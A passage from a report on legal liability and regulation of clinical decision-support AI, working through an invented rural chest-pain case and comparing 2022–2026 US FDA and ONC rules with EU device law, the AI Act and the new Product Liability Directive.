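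One good reason for the policy is that boards have power only over the people they license, and cannot suspend a software company. A patient also benefits from having one identifiable person who cannot blame the computer. The policy also matches current practice. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that health care providers are still the liable party in most states (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

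The main objection, which the Kano study supports, is that responsibility does not help people tell good advice from bad. Physicians have more training than the health workers in that study, but they may be unable to see that a tool relied on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Second, some employers require staff to use a tool or, like Penda, press them to act on its warnings, so the physician is held responsible for a choice that was partly the employer's. If clinicians bear most of the liability, developers also have less financial reason to reduce errors that only they can measure.

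The policy also fits rural care awkwardly because it is addressed to physicians. Nursing boards, not medical boards, usually license the nurse practitioner who enters the data and reads the rating. Where state law requires a supervising physician, that physician might never have seen the patient or the tool.

### The chest-pain case, defendant by defendant

#### The nurse practitioner

The nurse practitioner owed the patient a duty of care, so her liability depends on breach and causation. A court would ask what a competent nurse practitioner would have done for a 58-year-old man with chest pain in a clinic ninety minutes from a cardiologist.

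The patient has a strong argument that does not depend on AI. A heart attack may not show in a blood test taken soon after the pain begins, which is why hospitals normally repeat the test. The American Heart Association's 2021 guideline on chest pain advises clinics not to delay a transfer to an emergency department for blood tests if they suspect a heart attack or the threat of one. If expert witnesses persuade the jury that this was the standard of care, then the clinician followed advice ("low risk, go home") that was both non-standard and wrong, which makes her liable according to the 2019 table.

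Her lawyer would argue that she had reasons for not suspecting a heart attack. If the pain had begun the day before and both the trace and the blood result were normal, a competent colleague might also have sent him home. In that case, she would have followed standard advice that turned out to be wrong, and would not be liable. When the pain began could matter more than anything about the software.

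Bernstein's results suggest that the tool's agreement would neither help nor hurt her much. A low error rate might help her if the jury hears about it. But the developer's figure may come from urban hospitals, and a clinic that has never tested the tool has no figure for its own patients.

#### The remote physician

The physician questioned the patient and so very probably owed him a duty of care. A court would compare the physician with a competent physician in the same field who gives advice by video. The clinic's lack of money would excuse little, because the physician was providing knowledge rather than equipment. A physician who accepted a single blood result without asking when the pain had started would have serious difficulty defending a negligence claim. Not being licensed in the patient's state would not normally prove that the advice was careless, but it could leave the physician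 uninsured.

A physician who read the electrocardiogram before learning the tool's rating, and recorded having done so, would have a better defence than one who heard at the start of the call that the tool had rated the patient as low risk. The physician might also argue that the nurse practitioner had already decided to discharge the patient. The patient would reply that she called because she was unsure, and that a firm "send him in" would have changed her mind.

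#### The clinic

The clinic is liable for any negligence by the nurse practitioner, whom it employs. It may also be liable for the physician's negligence under the doctrine of apparent authority. If the clinic is a health centre with federal liability cover, the United States replaces it as the defendant in claims over the nurse practitioner's negligence.

The claim about the clinic's own conduct is less certain. The patient could compare the tool to a new member of staff, whose record a hospital must check before hiring and at intervals afterwards. No reported decision seems to have applied that duty to AI. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, New Mexico's Court of Appeals left open whether a hospital must investigate the devices it supplies. It doubted the value of a duty that would cost a great deal and add little safety, since one hospital has far less data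 than the FDA. That reasoning favours a small clinic, but it is less persuasive if nobody else reviewed the tool, which is the case for much decision-support software.

Simpler failures would be easier to prove, such as a clinic never telling staff that the tool assumes a repeat blood test, or ignoring an update. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, plaintiffs could sue a hospital in ordinary negligence for allegedly failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

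#### The developer

The developer would show the court its licence and argue, as in *Sampson*, that the clinicians made the decision. The patient's best reply would be that the developer knew the model underestimated risk in rural patients, or was unreliable with a single early blood test, and did not warn the clinic. To prove this, he would need the developer's test results, but would not have to explain how the model works internally. He could demand the results once a court let the claim proceed, but might never see them if the judge dismissed the claim at the start.

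Losing that claim could also reduce what the patient recovers from the other defendants. In some states each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and the clinicians can ask the jury to assign a share to a company that is no longer in the case. If the jury assigned 40% of the fault to the company, the patient might have to bear 40% of his losses himself.

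## 2022 to 2026: US oversight of decision-support tools is built up and then reduced

The chest-pain patient's best evidence in a claim against the developer would be the developer's own test results. The clinic also needed those results before it chose the tool. Rules from two federal agencies could have helped. The FDA decides which decision-support tools are medical devices and need its review, and ONC, the federal health-technology office, decides what an electronic health record must do to be certified. Both agencies added requirements starting in 2022 and relaxed them in 2026.

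### The FDA's strict reading of 2022

The Cures Act exempts decision-support tools from regulation as medical devices if they meet four criteria, and the FDA took almost six years to finalize its interpretation of those criteria. The exemption was much narrower in the final guidance of 28 September 2022 than in the 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, so some tools that had looked exempt now counted as devices.

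The third criterion, that a tool must support or advise a professional, caused most of the problems. The FDA accepted a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, even a ranked one, because the clinician still had to choose. It did not accept a single specific answer, which it saw as directing the clinician. It treated risk scores for a particular disease the same way, as well as any message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. It also excluded tools meant for time-critical decisions.

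The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the computer gave no prompt. The agency thought this more likely when software gives only one answer or when the clinician has no time to consider alternatives. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA still cites only one article for this concern, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The Kenyan studies are better evidence, but their results are mixed, since clinicians accepted some harmful advice and also neglected sound warnings. A rule against single answers could help only with the harmful advice, not with the neglected warnings.

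Hospitals had used sepsis scores built into their record systems for years before the FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, in April 2024.

### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction to the new version on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

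The main change is that the FDA now applies "enforcement discretion" to a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. This means that the FDA does not intend to enforce device law against the tool. According to the law firm Covington, developers wanted this change because the old reading seemed to require a list of options even when good practice allowed only one.

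Lawyers disagree about how far the FDA has changed its position. Cooley writes that software that gives a single recommendation can now count as exempt. Covington, like Gonzalez and Newberger, thinks the FDA has kept its reading of the statute and merely chosen not to enforce it. The guidance supports the second view, because it still lists a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output" as failing the third criterion. The difference could matter to a clinic, because the FDA can start enforcing its reading without any change in the law, and the clinic's tool would then need a clearance it never had. The FDA also has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

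The FDA relaxed its oversight of risk predictions in the same way. It deleted its statement that risk scores fail the third criterion and gave examples of scores it will not oversee. One predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. Another estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. But the FDA will still oversee the cardiovascular tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data with no established relevance.

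The FDA still treats time-critical tools as devices. It moved most of its discussion of them from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry cannot review the basis of a suggestion. Covington points out that the agency has never defined "time-critical".

### The chest-pain tool under both versions

The answer depends on what the tool takes in and what it predicts. Each version in the table is assumed to meet every criterion not in question.

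| What the tool does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the electrocardiogram trace itself | Device | Device |
| Uses typed findings and blood results to say whether the patient may be having a heart attack | Device | Device |
| Predicts a heart attack within 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Predicts a heart attack within six weeks | Device | Unclear |
| Predicts long-term cardiovascular risk at a routine visit | Device | FDA does not enforce |
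| Lists possible causes of a non-urgent complaint | Exempt | Exempt |
| Names one cause of a non-urgent complaint, where others are highly improbable | Device | FDA does not enforce |

The answer therefore does not change for the tool in the invented case. The FDA's 2026 examples of devices include an almost identical tool, which uses changes noted on an electrocardiogram report, together with cardiac blood results, to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. If the nurse practitioner types in her reading of the trace, the tool meets the first criterion but fails the third and fourth.

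The answer is different for less urgent decisions. A tool that estimates the same man's long-term risk at an annual check-up needed FDA review in 2022 but can now be used without it. Relaxing the requirement is reasonable here because the clinic will see him again and can correct a poor estimate.

Emergency departments already use a paper score called HEART, which estimates the chance of a serious cardiac event over about six weeks, to help decide who can go home. A developer could describe a similar AI tool as a predictor of medium-term risk and cite the FDA's cardiovascular example, even though clinicians would use the tool for an urgent decision. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said what period beyond 24 hours would be long enough.

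None of this guarantees that anyone has reviewed the tool the nurse practitioner uses. The developer is still the first to judge whether FDA rules apply to it, and FDA guidance binds neither the company nor a court. A company that disagreed with the guidance could argue that the statute does not mention time-critical decisions, and federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since 2024.

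A tool for heart attacks, strokes or sepsis should have an FDA clearance or other authorisation, which a clinic can check in public records. If there is none, the clinic should ask the developer to explain why in writing. A patient could not sue to enforce device law, which is the federal government's job, but the patient's lawyer might use a missing clearance as evidence that the clinic chose the tool carelessly.

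### What a clinician must be able to check

An exempt tool must also let the clinician review the basis of each suggestion. Under both versions of the guidance, the FDA recommends that the developer state the tool's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. The developer should describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm, including which patients' data it used, so that clinicians can judge whether those patients resemble their own. The tool should also show the information it has about the patient and flag missing data.

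An FDA example shows how demanding this can be. A tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA still considers the tool a device because the developer has not disclosed how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

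The FDA asks for somewhat less in the 2026 version. A developer may summarize its general approach at a level of detail suited to the user, and should avoid overloading the clinician with information. Gonzalez and Newberger, who considered the 2022 demands almost impossible to meet, welcome the change for companies with complex or secret algorithms. They also ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score that nobody has properly validated can harm patients.

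For a rural clinic, the description of the data is the most useful part of a developer's disclosure. A nurse practitioner who cannot check the model's calculation can still learn from the description whether the model was tested only in city hospitals. Developers of exempt tools have good reason to provide it, because they may lose the exemption if they don't, but nobody routinely checks that they have.

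### HTI-1 and the label inside the health record

ONC addressed disclosure more directly in its rule HTI-1, finalised in December 2023, which applied to certified electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data. MLO, a laboratory trade publication, reported at the time that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified systems. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls HTI-1's disclosure criterion the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

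From January 2025, a certified system that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, known as "source attributes" or, more loosely, a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data behind it, how the developer validated it and how well it performed
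- plans for maintaining and monitoring it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a mediocre tool complied if the information on its card was truthful. It also did not cover tools that a clinic bought separately and used outside its record system.

Even so, HTI-1 suited small hospitals unusually well, because their models often come from their electronic health record vendor. Under the rule, a hospital with 15 beds got the same model card as a university hospital, with no extra effort.

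### HTI-5 removes the label

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have withdrawn the requirement and removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had scaled back its plans considerably, but the final rule still withdraws the requirement. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to provide the 31 attributes or follow the risk-management requirements. Pennic (2026) adds in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that they no longer have to review and update that information regularly.

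ONC gave several reasons. It said that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. The savings it had expected from transparency had not appeared. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that oversight was uneven because other health care technology companies did not face the same duty. In the final rule, ONC added that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

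The government estimates the savings at $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains is the present value of about $108 million a year forever. This figure covers the whole of HTI-5, of which the cards are one part. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system developers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though it was still studying the rule.

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because the people who buy tools and oversee safety have time to read a model card even if a nurse on a night shift does not.

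The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed objection, based partly on its own inquiry. In 2022 it began asking hospitals about bias in the software they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they could not see how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The department argued that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians found them hard to use.

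The department also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who responded rated transparency as important. This is weak evidence of need, since CHAI promotes its own model card and its members are likely to favour such cards. The rating also doesn't show whether members read them. ONC's evidence is no stronger, because the requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, and a lack of published evidence that anyone used the cards does not show that nobody did.

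A study that the department cites in a footnote provides a better argument for disclosure. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that many hospitals used through their record system. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. The developer later overhauled it. The study also shows the limit of a model card, because the developer's own figures would have reassured a hospital that read them. A card contains the company's claims about its testing, and somebody else then has to test whether those claims hold locally.

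Developers may continue to publish cards, and a hospital may demand the same information in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends making this demand and suggests repeating it whenever the developer updates the model. A clinic that signs a standard contract probably cannot insist on this, though a large health system can.

Without the card, both patients and clinics would find it harder to prove in court what anyone knew about a tool. If the chest-pain tool had been part of the clinic's record system, a card might have disclosed that the developer had never tested it on rural patients. The patient could have cited that disclosure against a clinic that ignored it, and the clinic could have cited a misleading card against the developer.

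### The duty not to discriminate

ONC pointed to the anti-discrimination rule as one of the remaining safeguards. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including almost any clinic that accepts Medicare or Medicaid. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI as well as paper charts and formulas used in clinical decisions.

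The clinic must not discriminate through its use of such a tool on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk have applied since 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. The duties concerning decision tools otherwise remained, and ONC was still relying on them a year later.

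The chest-pain tool falls under the rule because it uses the patient's age. That does not make the tool unlawful, since age is medically relevant to heart disease, but the clinic must know that the tool uses age and consider whether it treats older patients unfairly. The federal health department said it would take account of a provider's size and resources, whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer had told the provider about possible discrimination. A small clinic therefore has a lighter burden than a large hospital. But the rule puts the duty on the clinic, not the developer, and HTI-5 removes the easiest way for the clinic to learn what is in the tool.

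The rule also misses serious bias in tools that do not use race as an input. A 2019 study in *Science*, which the California letter describes, examined one such algorithm, which selected patients for extra care. It used past health spending as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A clinic that searched only for tools with race as an input would not have found it, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

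An algorithm based on spending would probably also underestimate the needs of rural patients, because people who live two hours from a specialist see specialists less often and cost less. But where a patient lives is not a protected characteristic, so a tool that works badly for rural people violates Section 1557 only if the error also falls on a protected group, such as older patients.

Enforcement is uncertain because most algorithmic bias is unintended and shows up as unequal results, and an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone. The regulation gives clinics a reason to list their tools and the tools' inputs, but it is a poor substitute for testing whether the tools work.

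### How many hospitals test their tools

As developers disclose less, hospitals' own tests matter more. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 federal hospital survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals that had higher operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models were more likely to run these checks.

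In the 2024 round, as the earlier table showed, rural and independent hospitals that used these models were less likely than urban ones to have checked most of them for accuracy. Among all hospitals, including those that use no predictive AI, about 20% of urban hospitals used the models without having checked most of them, compared with 22% of rural hospitals, 21% of critical access hospitals and 22% of independent ones. These shares are similar because small hospitals were less likely both to use the models and to check them.

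That balance will not last if adoption grows faster than testing. Only half of critical access hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. If they adopted it as widely as urban hospitals and tested it at the same rate as now, the share with mostly unchecked models would rise from 21% to about 33%. Lighter federal rules and staff shortages both encourage adoption, but neither increases the staff available for testing.

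The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "check" could be anything from a statistical study to a quick look at a vendor's dashboard. The survey also excludes free-standing clinics, which probably test less than any group it covers.

### What accreditors ask for, and what a small hospital can do

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, and CHAI issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. Its seven parts cover governance structure and policies, privacy and openness with patients, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, and many critical access hospitals do not use the Joint Commission for accreditation.

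A critical access hospital can do much of this. One manager can keep a list of tools, write a two-page policy and make sure staff know what each tool is for. The hospital can tell patients when AI plays a part in their care. It can also report errors to a patient safety organisation, and federal law generally protects those reports from use in lawsuits.

A clinic can also record how often clinicians override a tool. Medicare kept such records for a pilot that uses AI to help approve treatments in advance, and a lawsuit made them public. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and approvals reached 84% after clinical staff had reviewed the cases, according to Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. Insurance approval is a different task from diagnosis, but a clinic that logs its overrides could notice a similar pattern.

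A small clinic has too few patients, as well as too little money, to test a tool reliably for accuracy and bias. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with chest pain a year, and five of them are having heart attacks. A tool that misses 15% of heart attacks would be dangerous, but it would have a 44% chance of catching all five. The staff could test it carefully for a year and conclude that it was perfect. Checking for bias is even harder, because the staff would have to divide those five patients into groups.

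If 20 such clinics combined their results, they would see about 100 heart attacks a year. The bad tool would miss about 15 of them, and a tool with a 5% miss rate would miss about five. The clinics could tell the two apart within a year if they all used the same version of the tool and followed up the patients they had sent home.

Some shared schemes help hospitals and clinics assess AI tools. In March 2024, Microsoft and a group of large health systems announced TRAIN, a network that planned to share methods for measuring how AI tools perform and to build a common register of results. Its members included OCHIN, which supplies record systems to community health centres, and TruBridge, a technology company that serves small rural hospitals. The Health AI Partnership, led from Duke University, advises community hospitals and health centres on choosing and monitoring tools. Epic, the largest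 vendor of hospital records, released free software in 2024 that hospitals can use to test models on their own patients. According to the California letter, CHAI has also put its model card into use with 36 health systems, though those named in the letter, such as Kaiser Permanente, are large.

Credentialing by proxy does not extend to AI tools, so a clinic that used a shared result would still have to persuade a court that relying on it was reasonable. The clinic would have a good argument that no competent clinic of its size could have done better alone. But the voluntary standards may count against it, because a patient's lawyer could present the Joint Commission's guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does, even if the clinic never agreed to follow it.

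### Faster access and unexamined tools

The case for lighter rules in rural care is serious. FDA review costs money and takes time, and a small company may drop a useful product to avoid it. A delay does more harm where no specialist is available to do the work instead. Patients also lose less than it may seem when a tool skips review, because FDA clearance usually proves little about patient outcomes.

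The case against lighter regulation concerns who bears the risk in the meantime. When the FDA does not regulate a tool, a clinician may be the first person outside the company to judge whether it works, and she does so one patient at a time. Alabama's *Sampson* decision shows that she may also face trial while the developer does not. A clinician who understands this may sensibly decline to use the tool, in which case lighter regulation has not made it available to her patients.

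From a rural clinic's point of view, HTI-5 is harder to defend than the FDA's revision, the other change of 2026. The FDA's revision mostly exempts tools for non-urgent decisions, which a clinic can revisit, and keeps tools for urgent ones under review, at least on paper. Developers had already built the displays that HTI-5 removes by January 2025, so removing them saves maintenance work but does little to bring an existing tool to a clinic sooner. It also takes information away from the buyers least able to get it by contract.

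Neither change settles how to regulate generative AI. Covington notes that the FDA presented its 2026 guidance as a measure on AI but did not explain in it how the criteria apply to medical chatbots for clinicians, or to software that drafts referral letters and prescription renewals. The criteria suit these tools poorly because the same chatbot can give a list of diagnoses in one answer and a single instruction in the next, and can move from a question about a rash to one about chest pain. FDA jurisdiction also depends on the developer's intended use, so a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use may not be a device, even if a nurse practitioner consults it every day.

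The AMA responded in 2026 by proposing risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine, to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation in devices. In principle, this would suit generative AI better than rules based on the form of an answer, because developers would have to produce more evidence for tools that could do more harm. The outcome also matters to physicians, who are likely to become responsible for any testing that the FDA does not require.

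The risk of a decision-support tool is hard to assess because it depends on where the tool is used. A chatbot that suggests causes of chest pain poses a modest risk in a hospital where a cardiologist will see the patient within the hour, but in a clinic ninety minutes away, its answer may determine whether the patient goes to hospital at all. If the FDA assessed such a tool only for use in well-staffed hospitals, it would underestimate the danger in the places with the strongest reason to use it.

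## 2021 to 2026: the European Union and Britain

In the European Union, device law can apply to a decision-support tool even if a clinician makes the final decision, which can exempt some tools in the United States. If the clinic in the chest-pain case were in an EU country, three laws would matter. The Medical Device Regulation controls whether the developer may sell the tool. The AI Act places duties on both the developer and the clinic. The Product Liability Directive determines when the developer must compensate an injured patient. Only the first is fully in force for such tools, because the new directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028.

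### How device law classes software

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Under it, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease in individual patients. In 2017, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prescribing program was a device, even though it never acted on the patient's body, because it used the patient's own data to check for drug interactions and excessive doses.

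The class of a device then depends on how much harm could follow from a wrong decision.

| Software that informs diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Lesser harm | IIa |

Most other medical software is in class I, and the maker can itself declare that the software meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must assess the device first. Notified bodies are independent testing organisations approved by a national authority.

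A missed heart attack can kill, so on a literal reading the chest-pain tool belongs in class III. Guidance from the EU's device authorities also considers how much the software influences the decision, which could put the tool in class IIb. In either class, a notified body must assess it. A tool that predicts the same man's long-term cardiovascular risk at a routine check-up would also need this assessment, although the FDA has chosen not to oversee such tools since January 2026.

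The main gap is in the oversight of older tools. Many developers put their software in the lowest class under the previous rules. They can keep selling it until the end of 2028 without a notified body's certificate if they applied for one in 2024 and have not significantly changed the design. The CE mark on a product does not show whether anyone outside the company has examined it, so a clinic should ask for the certificate.

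The rules may soon become lighter. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising them to reduce the burden on device makers, and the European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for a clinic that cannot test a tool itself.

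### What the AI Act asks of the developer and the clinic

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, an AI device is "high-risk" under the AI Act if medical device law requires an outside assessment of it. The chest-pain tool would qualify.

| | Developer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test the tool on data that suit its intended patients and setting | Enter relevant data, as far as the clinic controls them |
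| Instructions | State the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Let a person understand the tool's limits and override it | Assign trained staff who have the authority to override it |
| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Problems | Monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents | Watch for risks, report them and stop using a tool that seems dangerous |

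The data duty is the most useful one for rural patients. It requires developers to take account of the geographical and practical setting where they intend the tool to be used. A company that sells a chest-pain tool to remote clinics would find it hard to justify testing it only in city hospitals. But the company could describe the intended setting as a hospital emergency department, and a remote clinic that bought the tool anyway would be using it contrary to the instructions.

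Under the AI Act's rules on human oversight, the people who oversee the tool must be able to interpret its output, know about automation bias and feel free to reject a result. An employer that criticises staff whenever they disagree with the software could breach its duty to give them the authority to oversee it. The Act does not require the overseer to be a specialist, so a nurse practitioner working alone could fill the role after suitable training.

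The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian national bioethics committees, in *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), doubt that such oversight is enough. They give the example of a system, certified as highly accurate, that reports a heart attack without an explanation. A clinician who wrongly disagreed with it would be liable and could not pass the cost to the manufacturer, so the safest course is always to agree. The committees want clinicians to see enough of a system's reasoning to challenge it as they would a colleague's opinion. That would make responsibility fairer, though the Kenyan and Nigerian results give little reason to expect clinicians to catch many more errors.

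A clinic may be able to delete its logs after six months, but an injured patient has three years to bring a product claim. A careful clinic would keep the logs for as long as it keeps the patient's medical record.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that would assess AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on standards being ready, but the Council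 and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

The chest-pain tool might face the earlier date, because the Act's list of stand-alone systems includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and a tool that helps decide whether a man with chest pain goes to hospital could be one. If so, the clinic must tell patients when it uses the tool to help make decisions about them, and patients can ask for an explanation of any such decision that seriously affects them. These two rights do not apply to every AI medical device.

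A developer that lawfully sells even one unit of a tool before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A clinic could therefore buy a tool in 2030 that has never had to meet the Act's data requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A public health service might be able to rely on that date, but a private rural practice could not.

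The new timetable may not settle how the AI Act applies to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act under which few of its articles apply directly. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected this in May 2026 when they agreed the timetable. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, now describes the revision of the device rules as the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

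### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, gives an injured patient a right to compensation from the developer. Neither device law nor the AI Act provides this right. Liability under the directive is strict, meaning that the patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

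The old law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new law expressly makes it one, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as the manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Pure information is not a product either. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. A developer that compared its tool's rating to that tip would have a weak argument, because the tool calculates the rating from the patient's own data.

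A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any effect of its ability to keep learning. If a product is meant to prevent harm, its failure to do so counts against it. Unlike in most American states, the patient does not have to propose a safer design. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

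#### Court-ordered disclosure

A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form. This helps patients whose lawyers would otherwise receive thousands of pages of test data. Developers can obtain disclosure from patients on similar terms.

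#### Presumptions

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm

If the patient proves a defect and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. For complex products, if the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, causation or both after disclosure, the court must presume whichever of these the patient has shown to be likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

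#### Defences

A developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from an update under the developer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The developer also has a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

Under the most contested defence, a developer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. The developer's own ignorance is not enough. Member states may remove this defence for certain products, so liability for the same defect can differ between them.

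### When the directive applies, and where

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older tools stay under the 1985 rules, which are unclear about software. If a developer substantially changes one through an update, the changed version should count as a new product, so frequent updates will bring many older tools under the directive.

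Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, the deadline given in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 to replace the country's product liability statute. Whether a state has met the deadline could decide a case, because a directive binds governments and a patient generally cannot enforce it against a private company until the state has enacted it. If the state is late, judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and a patient who loses out because of the delay might have a claim against the state.

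### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. It covered fault-based claims, including those against the users of AI as well as its makers. To help patients prove their claims, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

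Governments and industry disagreed about whether the EU needed another liability law on top of the new product rules. In February 2025 the Commission said it foresaw no agreement, and that October it formally withdrew the proposal. The bioethics committees see the withdrawal as a sign of the subject's complexity.

The chest-pain patient lost little when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Recital 15 of the proposal excluded cases in which AI only advised a person who then made the decision, on the ground that such cases were no harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects that this reasoning ignores hidden biases and false correlations that a clinician cannot be expected to detect. Berz is right that these make negligence harder to prove, but because of the exclusion, the proposal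 would have helped most the patients treated by autonomous clinical AI.

Each country's negligence law therefore still governs claims against clinicians and clinics, and those laws differ. German law presumes causation once a patient has proved a gross error in treatment. In Italy, a patient can usually sue the hospital in contract, which is easier than proving the fault of an employed doctor. The bioethics committees note that strict liability is an exception in the civil law of Portugal, Spain and Italy. They warn that imposing it on doctors as well as manufacturers could discourage the use of AI.

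The World Health Organization's European office surveyed the 53 countries in its region, which extends well beyond the EU, and published the results in November 2025. Of the 50 that answered, fewer than 10% had liability standards for AI in health. Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adoption, reported by 86%. Where there is no such standard, patients can still bring claims under ordinary negligence and product law, but clinicians cannot look up how far they may rely on a tool.

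### The chest-pain case under the new directive

Suppose the tool first went on sale in 2027, in a country that had enacted the directive on time. The patient would bring his product claim against the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can instead sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU, so he need not sue in California.

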